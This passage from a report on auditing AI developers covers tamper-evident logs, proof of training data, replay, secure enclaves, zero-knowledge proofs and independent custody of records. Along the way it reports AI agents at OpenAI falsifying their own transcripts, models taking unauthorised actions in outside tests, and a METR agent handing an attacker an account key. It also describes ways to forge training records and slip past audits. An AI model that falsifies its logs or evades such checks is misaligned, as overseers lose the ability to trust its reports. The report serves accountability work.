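The outsiders have 71 and the altered log gives fa, so they know someone has changed it. The customer can also check her own conversation without seeing anyone else's. The insurer gives her 80 and 5d. She hashes her conversation to get 19, combines it with 80 to get b3, and combines that with 5d to get 71. Each time the log doubles in size, she needs one more fingerprint. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes logs of this kind for AI agents, cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 KB.

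The insurer will have more conversations the next day, so the root will change. In an append-only log, the insurer must also supply a short proof that the new tree contains all the old entries, unchanged and in the same order. Certificate Transparency, a public system that records the certificates websites use to prove their identity, already does this for billions of certificates.

An insurer could still keep two logs, each consistent by itself, and show one to its customers and the other to the regulator. Outside witnesses can catch this by comparing the roots they have received, but some AI logging tools have no witnesses. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a tool that signs its records of an AI system's decisions but provides only local evidence, because it has no public service or witness. AWS has an integrity check for its cloud logs, but customers have to trust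 AWS to run it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that relying on the operator doesn't work when the operator is a party to the dispute. AWS's check might therefore be good enough for a dispute between the insurer and its customer, but not for one between the insurer and AWS.

### Why an unchanged log can still be incomplete

If the insurer had left the burst-pipe conversation out of the log on 3 March, the tree would have had three entries and a valid root, and every later check would have succeeded. A commitment proves that nobody has changed a file since the company committed to it, but not that the company committed to every file.

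If the chatbot gave each customer a signed receipt with the fingerprint of her conversation, she could prove that the insurer had left the conversation out of its records. This would work only for customers who kept their receipts, and an auditor would still have no way to count the conversations that never produced one.

Training records are easier to check for omissions than chat logs, because everything the developer trained on affects the weights. If an auditor could repeat the whole training run from a known starting point and get exactly the same weights, that would rule out undisclosed data in that model. Repeating the whole run is far too expensive for most auditors, so researchers have looked for ways to check only part of it.

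### Proof of learning and proof of training data

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a way for a company to prove that it had trained a model, for example if someone else claimed to own it. The company saves checkpoints during training and records the data used between them. A verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and compares the results. The method was meant to ensure that faking these records would take at least as much work as training the model.

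Researchers soon found ways to fake a training record with less computation than real training takes. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presented attacks that require modifying the training data. Someone who has stolen a model can add noise to the data, designed so that each step of a fake run moves towards the stolen weights. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) described further attacks, including fake records that contain an impossible step and still pass the check. Part of the problem is that training on ordinary hardware doesn't give exactly the same result twice, so the verifier has to accept small differences, and an attacker can hide changes among them.

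Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gave these records a new purpose, which was to let governments check that companies and other countries were following rules on AI training. He called the data, settings and intermediate weights a "training transcript". Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, then defined proof of training data as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. Their version works like this:

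1. The developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes with a random number to make a seed.
2. The seed determines both the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data.
3. The developer trains the model and saves regular checkpoints.
4. The auditor receives the data, code and checkpoints, and confirms that the seed gives the reported starting weights and data order.
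5. The auditor runs a cheap test on every segment between checkpoints, then retrains the suspicious ones and some chosen at random.

The seed defeats the earlier attacks because changing even one bit of the dataset completely changes the order of its items. An attacker can't design an item to push the weights in a particular direction without knowing what the weights will be when training reaches that item.

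A model briefly memorizes the data it has just been trained on, so each checkpoint should be unusually good at predicting the data from the segment before it. Testing 1% of the data for this effect and checking the seed takes about 1.3% of the computing power used for the original training. Retraining segments takes additional computing power. In experiments on GPT-2 and on Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, the tests detected attempts to join two training runs together or to invent the checkpoints between them.

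The tests can miss a modest amount of undisclosed data in a few segments, so Choi and colleagues warn that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors, two of the main reasons to audit training data. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer doesn't have the data in advance. The auditor needs the weights, the data and suitable hardware, which a developer may refuse to provide.

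### How many segments to check

If a share *f* of the segments is false and the auditor checks *k* of them at random, the probability of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

Each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on an honest segment, and the developer escapes only if all *k* checks do. If 5% of segments are false, 59 checks give 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. The total number of segments hardly matters, so 59 checks work about as well for a run of a million segments as for a run of a thousand. The share of false ones matters much more:

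| Share of segments that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The developer chooses *f*, and a developer trying to avoid detection will keep it small. If only one segment out of 10,000 is false, the auditor has to check 9,500 different segments for a 95% chance of finding it.

The formula also assumes that:

- the developer commits to every segment before finding out which ones the auditor will check
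- the auditor chooses at random
- replaying a false segment always exposes it
- the list of segments covers the whole run

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) makes the first condition explicit. The developer publishes a Merkle root for each pass through the data, and segments are then chosen using a random number that didn't exist when the root was published, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. *OVIG* (2026) does much the same. The third condition often fails when the auditor has to tolerate small differences. If a replay exposes a false segment only half the time, the 59 checks give a 78% chance of catching one instead of 95%.

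Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, calculated how often checking a sample of the work would catch a cloud company that cheats when fine-tuning a model for a customer. They divided the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. If the company skipped half the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks would catch it 99% of the time. But if it tampered with 10% of the model's parameters in a single step, checking half the blocks would catch it only 50% of the time.

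An auditor who knows what to look for can do better than random sampling. If the company poisoned 10% of the training examples, checking 20% of the blocks at random would have a 36% chance of revealing the poisoning. Checking half as many blocks, all of them where data enters the model, would raise the chance to 98%.

Concentrating on the wrong training steps can also make an audit slower. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) had the auditor focus on steps with unusual statistics, such as a sudden change in how much the weights moved. They timed audits designed to have at least a 90% chance of selecting a false step. Compared with random sampling, this approach took 49% less time when five steps had an altered learning rate, but 38% more when five updates had been skipped, which didn't look unusual. Xia and colleagues decided how many steps to check using their knowledge of the planted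 errors, which a real auditor wouldn't have in advance.

### Exact replay

Recent projects have tried to remove the small differences between runs, so that the auditor can insist on an exact match. Xia and colleagues did this by restricting how the chips calculate. In one test, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted three false records. An audit of ten random steps found one of them, at step 35, where the weights hadn't changed in the record but had changed in the replay. The auditor had to replay 34 steps to check eight, because each replay starts from an earlier checkpoint.

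Recording the run for exact replay made training 13% to 50% slower for 7-billion-parameter models, depending on the length of the text. The auditor also needs the same type of chip and software as the developer, because different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders. Computers round after each addition, so a different order changes the last digits of the result.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) got around this with a software library that forces every chip to add numbers in the same order. Their company, Gensyn, used it to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. It published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same result. No single person is likely to replay the whole run, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to certify different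 steps.

If volunteers eventually certified every step, they would solve the completeness problem for this one model's training data. But the run had roughly 85,000 steps, and if even 1% went unchecked, something could be hidden in about 850 of them. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few examples can be enough to create a backdoor.

Making replay exact across different chips also made training about five times slower than with well-optimised ordinary software, and few developers would accept that for their largest models. Gensyn also published its entire dataset, which most developers won't do. A developer with a private corpus could let an auditor replay steps on its premises instead, but then the public couldn't help check the training.

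### Audits inside secure hardware

Some chips can run software in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement about which code and data it ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use these features to test a model without showing the weights to the auditor or the test questions to the developer:

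1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test.
2. The developer and the auditor each confirm, from an attestation, that the enclave is running the agreed software.
3. The developer sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
4. The enclave runs the test, then publishes the score in a public log with fingerprints of the model and the test.
5. When a customer later asks a question, another enclave confirms that it has the same model and attaches an attestation to the answer.

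The last step would link one past answer to one model, which statistical tests of a model's identity can't do. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar record for AI systems that score grant applications, and adds the prompt and a timestamp from a trusted authority. If the insurer had used such a system, the customer could have proved what the chatbot told her, which model produced the answer and what instructions it had.

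Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Testing a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a normal AI chip, and was more than 100 times slower. The compressed model scored 51% on a general knowledge test and the original scored 59%, so an audit of the compressed model doesn't fully apply to the original.

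Newer chips have removed much of this slowdown. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that NVIDIA's H100 chip processed 4% to 8% less text with the protection on. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that users waited 21% to 30% longer for answers. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of only 1% to 3% on the more recent B200 with careful configuration, including for a model with 229 billion parameters, but 30% to 40% with standard software. Training on eight chips was 10% to 13% slower. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they tested how much the protection slows the chips but not whether it works.

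Large training runs still don't fit in one enclave. Jin and colleagues therefore train the model on normal chips, record hashes during training and replay only sampled blocks in secure hardware. The customer gets the check's results without seeing the weights. Their method slowed fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model by 11% to 28%. It also required at least 179 GB of storage for every 2,048 training examples, so storing the evidence for a large run could be a bigger problem than collecting it.

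### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can show, without revealing its secret data, that a calculation on that data gave a particular result. The auditor checks the proof mathematically and doesn't have to trust the company's hardware.

Cryptographically proving an entire training run is still impractical for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for a model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Fine-tuning is easier to prove if the developer trains only a small set of added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days.

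Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the questions or substitute another model. For a 512-token question, they estimate that generating the proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check it in under half a second. A test with 500 such questions would take about 18 hours on the largest model, which is slow but feasible. These estimates are sums of timings for the separate operations, measured on synthetic data.

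A proof of a model's score doesn't show how the developer trained it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes ZkAudit, a system that tries to cover both. The developer commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can ask questions later, so in principle an author could find out whether her book was in the dataset without the developer revealing anything else. But Liang and colleagues list ZkAudit at 328 seconds per training step for a model with 3.5 million parameters, and the models she is likely to be worried about are thousands of times larger.

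### Four ways to defeat the proof

A dishonest company doesn't have to break the mathematics. It can fail to log something, log something false, do the work on a system that the auditor doesn't know about, or tamper with the hardware. Here is how each method would cope:

| Method | Records never logged | False records from the start | A second, undisclosed system | Compromised hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
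| Public log with witnesses | Missed, unless someone has a receipt | Missed | Missed | Protects entries already in the log, but not new ones |
| Replay of training segments | Caught if the auditor replays an affected segment | Catches false calculations, but not false claims about where data came from | Missed | No problem if the auditor replays on its own machines |
| Secure hardware | Missed if the activity took place outside the enclave | Shows what the enclave did with a record, but not whether the record was true | Missed | Can fail completely |
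| Zero-knowledge proof | Missed | Catches false calculations, but not false inputs | Missed | The proof is still sound, but secrets may leak |

False records are a particular risk when an AI system can write to its own log. The agents that falsified their transcripts at OpenAI did so before anyone had copied them, so hashing the transcripts afterwards would have preserved the falsified versions. Similarly, a replay could confirm that a developer trained on certain books, but not that it had paid for them.

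None of the four methods can find an undisclosed system. Shavit proposes tracking the chips, because a large training run needs thousands of them. Each chip would save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random times, and the developer would have to produce a training transcript that accounted for it. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to read the fingerprints and look for tampering. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

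Shavit calculated how many inspections this would take if a company had 100,000 H100 chips and secretly used some of them for a training run of about 10^25 operations. Inspectors would need to check about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days. A run the size of GPT-3, which was about 30 times smaller, would require about 24,000 checks. So the plan would work best for the largest models. It would also miss chips companies bought before the tracking began, and it would have to exempt some chips used for other work, such as climate modelling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of logging weights on chips as medium and estimates that it would take one to five years.

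Compromised hardware is a serious problem for attestation because the company under audit may own the chips. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can generally defeat its protections, but that this usually leaves damage an inspector could find. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves without opening the chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on secure hardware from several manufacturers, so that a cheat would have to break every system to forge a result that everyone trusted. But the developer would have to load its weights onto all of these systems, which increases the risk of theft because breaking any one of them would expose the weights.

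## Records held by an independent party

A hash can show that a company has changed a file, but it can't recover a file the company has deleted. To protect against that loss, someone else needs a copy, or enough control over the original to prevent its deletion. Four arrangements could end the audited company's sole control over its records.

| Arrangement | Who holds the record | Who can open it | Who would probably pay | What happens in a dispute |
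|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | An agent keeps a sealed copy | Whoever the contract names, after an agreed event | The company, perhaps with its customers | An arbitrator or court decides whether the event has happened |
| Secure room or remote system | The company or an independent host | Auditors get answers to approved queries | The company or the host | A query that the owner rejects doesn't run |
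| Regulator's copy | The regulator | The regulator's staff | Taxpayers, or companies through a levy | The company can go to court |
| Split key | Anyone can store the encrypted file; several parties hold parts of the key | Enough key holders acting together | The key holders, as they agree | A holder who refuses can block access, unless the others have enough parts |

### A sealed copy in escrow

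Businesses that depend on a supplier's software sometimes use escrow. The supplier deposits its source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes out of business. An insurer could use escrow for its chatbot's logs by sending an agent an encrypted copy of the day's conversations each night. The contract would require the agent to release a conversation if the customer in it complained. If the insurer later rewrote the chatbot's answer about a burst pipe in its own logs, the agent would still have the original.

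An agent that never opens the files can't tell whether they are complete, or even readable. It could open a few random deposits each month and compare them with receipts that customers have kept, but this would weaken the guarantee that deposits stay sealed.

The wording of the contract's release condition can determine which side has to sue in a dispute. If both sides have to agree that a complaint is valid, the insurer can block the release by disagreeing. The contract could instead tell the agent to release the conversation after 14 days unless a court forbids it. The insurer would then have to sue to stop the release, whereas normally the customer has to sue to obtain the record.

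Storage is cheap, even for weights. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Guarding that drive costs more, and the agent would be liable for losing weights worth far more than its fee.

Some evidence can't go into escrow. Brundage and colleagues list 37 kinds of information that an auditor might use. Test results, approval emails and board minutes are small files that a developer could deposit on the day it releases a model. But the list also includes staff interviews, casual conversations and the ability to fine-tune the model, which an auditor can get only if the company cooperates.

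### Splitting the key

A company that doesn't want to trust a single escrow agent can encrypt the file and split the key. In Shamir's secret sharing, the key is a number, say 5. The company draws a line that starts at a height of 5 and rises by a random amount, say 3, with each step. It keeps the height after one step (8), gives an escrow agent the height after two (11), and gives a regulator the height after three (14). Any two of them can draw the line and follow it back to 5. One alone can't, because a line through a single point could have any slope. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

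If opening the file requires both of two shares, the company can make the evidence unreadable by pretending to lose its own. If any two of three shares are enough, the agent and the regulator can open the file without the company. The three-share arrangement also protects better against accidents. If each share independently has a 5% chance of being lost, the chance that the file becomes unreadable falls from 9.75% to 0.7%. However, if each share has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that thieves get enough shares to open the file rises from 0.25% to 0.7%.

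*Auditor in a box*, a 2026 proposal with an early prototype, gives the key to a program instead of a person. One use is for customers who want zero data retention from a developer that wants to check for misuse:

1. The customer and the developer sign a plan that sets out what the developer may ask.
2. Secure hardware creates a pair of keys and keeps the one that can decrypt the logs.
3. The developer encrypts each conversation with the other key and stores it, but can't read it.
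4. A language model inside the hardware answers the permitted questions and releases only what the plan allows, which might be a single yes or no.

If the model wrongly flags a conversation, the customer can appeal by correcting the data or proposing a second question to clarify the case. The program checks the appeal under rules both sides have signed, so neither can use the appeal to extract extra information.

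This protects privacy better than it protects evidence. The developer still stores the encrypted logs and can delete them. The decryption key works only on one particular chip, so the logs could become unreadable if that chip failed. The prototype also isn't secure yet, because anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data.

The proposal also suggests that an outside evaluator could use the system for repeated checks, such as a weekly yes-or-no answer on whether a developer is training on its model's hidden reasoning. The evaluator would have to return regularly to confirm that the developer hadn't moved the training elsewhere.

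### The rule for drug trials

In a drug trial, the sponsor, usually a drug company, organises the study, and an investigator, usually a doctor, runs it at a hospital or clinic. The International Council for Harmonisation sets international standards for these trials. Its *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* says the sponsor should not have "exclusive control" of the data that the trial's systems capture, "in order to prevent undetectable changes".

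Other parts of the guideline support this rule. The sponsor should not change data that the investigator or a patient entered unless it has a good reason, gets the investigator's agreement first and documents the change. The investigator should have timely access to the data during the trial and to whatever they need to keep afterwards. The sponsor should ask the investigator to endorse the reported data at set milestones, and should restrict editing before the final analysis.

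Records are protected here because two parties with different interests hold them. Neither party has to be independent, since sponsors commonly pay the investigators, and no neutral archive is required. The same approach would work well for AI logs. If AWS and the insurer both had the burst-pipe exchange, the insurer couldn't safely rewrite its own copy. It would also work for safety tests if outside testers kept their own transcripts, which METR couldn't do at OpenAI.

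The comparison with clinical trials doesn't work for training data. A trial investigator helps produce the data and needs it to treat patients, so a second party already holds it. Nobody outside an AI developer normally sees how its training data is assembled. A trial's protocol also specifies in advance which data to collect, whereas a chatbot's logs contain whatever users tell it, including things they wouldn't want a second company to have.

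### Secure rooms and remote queries

The US government lets researchers study confidential data in its Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains how they work. Researchers with a special sworn status enter the building without their own electronics, write their analysis on a secure computer and leave without results. The centre's staff then review the project, run the code and send them the results.

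The staff who approve the code don't work for the people or businesses that the data describes. A secure room takes control away from a developer only if somebody else runs it. When the New York Times searched OpenAI's training data, OpenAI supplied the room and the laptops.

OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes software called PySyft that does much the same remotely. The owner loads its real records along with fake ones in the same format. An auditor writes code using the fake records and submits it. If the owner approves, the code runs on the real records and the auditor gets the answer. According to *OpenMined*, a UK government case study, four outside researchers used this system to query logs of how people interacted with the recommendation systems at Dailymotion and LinkedIn. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes the nonprofit's search for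 harmful material in a non-public training dataset hosted by the research group EleutherAI.

The owner in these projects still holds the records and can refuse to answer a question, though an auditor could at least publish a list of the refusals. Fake records also make it hard to notice anything unexpected. METR's investigators, for example, could hardly have written a query in advance to find out that "PHASEONE" was an agent.

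An independent host would solve the first problem, but OpenMined argues that good ones are rare. The host needs the trust of everyone involved and enough expertise to judge which uses of the data are appropriate. Organisations with that expertise often work in the same industry, which gives them a conflict of interest.

### A test that neither side could read

OpenMined proposes replacing the host with secure hardware that runs only what both sides have approved. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, and only 71 seconds of that was computing time.

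Google DeepMind ran a more realistic trial in 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the company wanted to show that outsiders could test a private model without giving its developer the questions, which might otherwise end up in training data. AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, ran one test using prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content.

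*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules. One party launches the secure system and pays for it, which lets that party switch it off but gives it no other privilege. Code runs only if both sides approve it. Each side can hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an agreed list that can't send data out. The parties also agree on who gets the results. AVERI decrypted the model's answers and judged them itself, so it could keep a record of the test that Google couldn't alter.

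Either side can stop a test by withholding approval, and there is no appeal. This arrangement is fine for a voluntary test, but it would be useless for investigating an unwilling company. The system also shuts down after the test, so a later auditor would need Google to supply the weights again.

AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code, because Google's model relied on some proprietary functions that would have been too hard to replace. Google was also the cloud company in this trial, and its own services signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues explain that the hardware protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against them.

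Flaws in the surrounding software can also undermine the hardware's protection. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in a similar system that processes WhatsApp messages. Eight were serious enough that attackers might have got around its privacy protections.

### Flight recorders and the regulator's copy

US aviation law has some of the clearest rules on handing records to an investigator. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records* requires an aircraft's operator to preserve the flight and voice recorders after an accident until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody of them or releases them. The operator must also keep every internal document about the accident until the board allows it to stop. Once the board has the recorders, the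 Code's *Access to and release of wreckage, records, mail, and cargo* limits access to people authorised by the board's lead investigator. The board releases the recorders when it no longer needs them.

The NTSB can still make an airline or manufacturer a party to the investigation if the company has useful technical knowledge, but the board decides whom to include. OpenAI, by contrast, decided for itself which investigators to include.

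In the Hugging Face investigation, a similar rule would have required OpenAI to keep its internal messages about the 27 June alert without waiting for a letter from the attorneys general. It would also have allowed an investigator to ask why staff let the test continue. Digital records are easier to take into custody than wreckage because an investigator can copy them and leave the originals in use.

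But an airline can't easily overlook a crash, whereas an AI company may not know for weeks that its agents have done something wrong, and outsiders may never find out. A duty to preserve records after an accident doesn't help if nobody knows the accident happened. Investigators would also need a definition of an AI "accident" that covers serious failures without requiring a company to preserve everything whenever a chatbot makes a mistake.

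Even in aviation, a record may be erased before investigators obtain it. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The NTSB obtained the cockpit voice recorder, but newer sound had overwritten the recording of the event, according to Airways' *U.S. mandates 25-hour cockpit voice recorders*. At the time, such recorders had to keep only the last two hours of sound. Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026) reports that new aircraft that seat 30 or more passengers now need recorders that keep 25 hours. AI logs can likewise be gone before an auditor requests them if a company deletes them after 30 days.

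Regulators don't generally have their own copies of leading AI models. The European Commission can demand access to the weights, but it can inspect them on the developer's servers without having its own copy. The UK AI Security Institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary (*How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*). Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights so that it could keep its test questions secret.

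### Every copy is a target

The main objection to independent custody is that each extra copy of a model or a set of chats creates another opportunity for theft. In August 2026, METR (2026) described two security incidents at its own organisation.

In March, a METR researcher put an app online to manage AI agents. An AI tool had written much of the app's code, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login. An attacker asked one of the agents for the key to METR's account with an AI developer and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of access to public models. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so much computing power. The developer had also donated the access, so there was no bill or spending limit.

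In May, hackers probed METR's systems. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made it possible to query unpublished data. The viewer's database should have covered only public models, but it accidentally included some output that METR classes as sensitive, a label it uses for private models and hidden reasoning. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes that nobody stole sensitive data in either incident. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal ones.

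METR had a security certification and rules for separating sensitive data, but some of that data still ended up in the wrong place. A custodian with several developers' weights would attract more capable thieves. Developers' own copies aren't safe either. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

The developer can reduce the risk by keeping the weights and giving the custodian only a hash. This may be a reasonable compromise in a dispute about a released model, but it is less suitable when the developer has a strong reason to delete the model.

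Alternatively, the custodian could hold only logs, which a thief can't use to run a model. But this shifts the risk from the developer to its users, who may have confided in a chatbot and never heard of the custodian. Encrypting the logs with a split key would help, since most of these conversations will never need to be opened.

Short holding periods reduce the risk further. Suppose a custodian has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year. The chance of a breach while it holds a given log is about 0.2% if it keeps the log for 30 days, and nearly 10% if it keeps it for five years. But people who discover harm late would need the longer period. The custodian could keep a log for longer when someone complains, but that wouldn't help people who don't yet know they were harmed.

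A custodian that also runs the model has to contain the model as well as guard it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI (2026) describe tests by outside organisations in which models went beyond the intended limits or took unauthorised actions.

### Who pays, and who can say no

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence to have in an audit. They published cost estimates in January 2026 and consider them very uncertain.

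| Level | What auditors would get | Rough cost | When it might be possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Several versions of the model through an API, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| 2: Moderate | Samples of training and test logs, some training data, computing records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: High | Weights, training data, detailed logs and internal messages about safety, over several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with enough investment |
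| 4: Very high | The same, plus tamper-evident logs throughout the company and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with enough investment |

Even at level 4, auditors would have the right to inspect the weights and training data but wouldn't hold their own copies. Independent custody might help most at level 2, where auditors check samples and assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. If an escrow agent held the logs, auditors could draw samples from the agent's copy instead of relying on the company to supply them.

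At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the company under audit to pay for the audit. At any level, the fee shouldn't depend on the result, and an auditor shouldn't rely too heavily on one client. Other industries often limit one client's share to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. There are so few leading AI developers that an auditor or an escrow agent could struggle to stay below that limit.

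Brundage and colleagues suggest nondisclosure agreements, liability for leaks and professional penalties for auditors who mishandle information. These measures are sensible, but a small nonprofit could never compensate a developer for stolen weights, and would probably refuse to hold them if it faced unlimited liability. Brundage and colleagues also want the law to protect auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, while still giving victims of careless auditors a remedy.

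When a company and its auditor disagree about access, Brundage and colleagues recommend quick mediation by an independent body. If the company still refuses without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do when they can't get the evidence they need. This gives an auditor some power even if it holds no data, weights or logs, but only if customers, investors or regulators care about the audit's result.

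*AViD Workshop 2026* notes that outside evaluators currently often have tight budgets and a limited view of how developers build their models. They also depend on the companies in less obvious ways. METR showed its account of the security incidents to several of the AI companies it works with before publishing it, and made some minor wording changes in response. OpenMined received early funding from Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. However, it credits a philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, with supporting this work from the first prototypes to the Gemini trial. A custodian with public funding and a legal right to its copy of the records could publish a critical report without worrying that the company would take them back.
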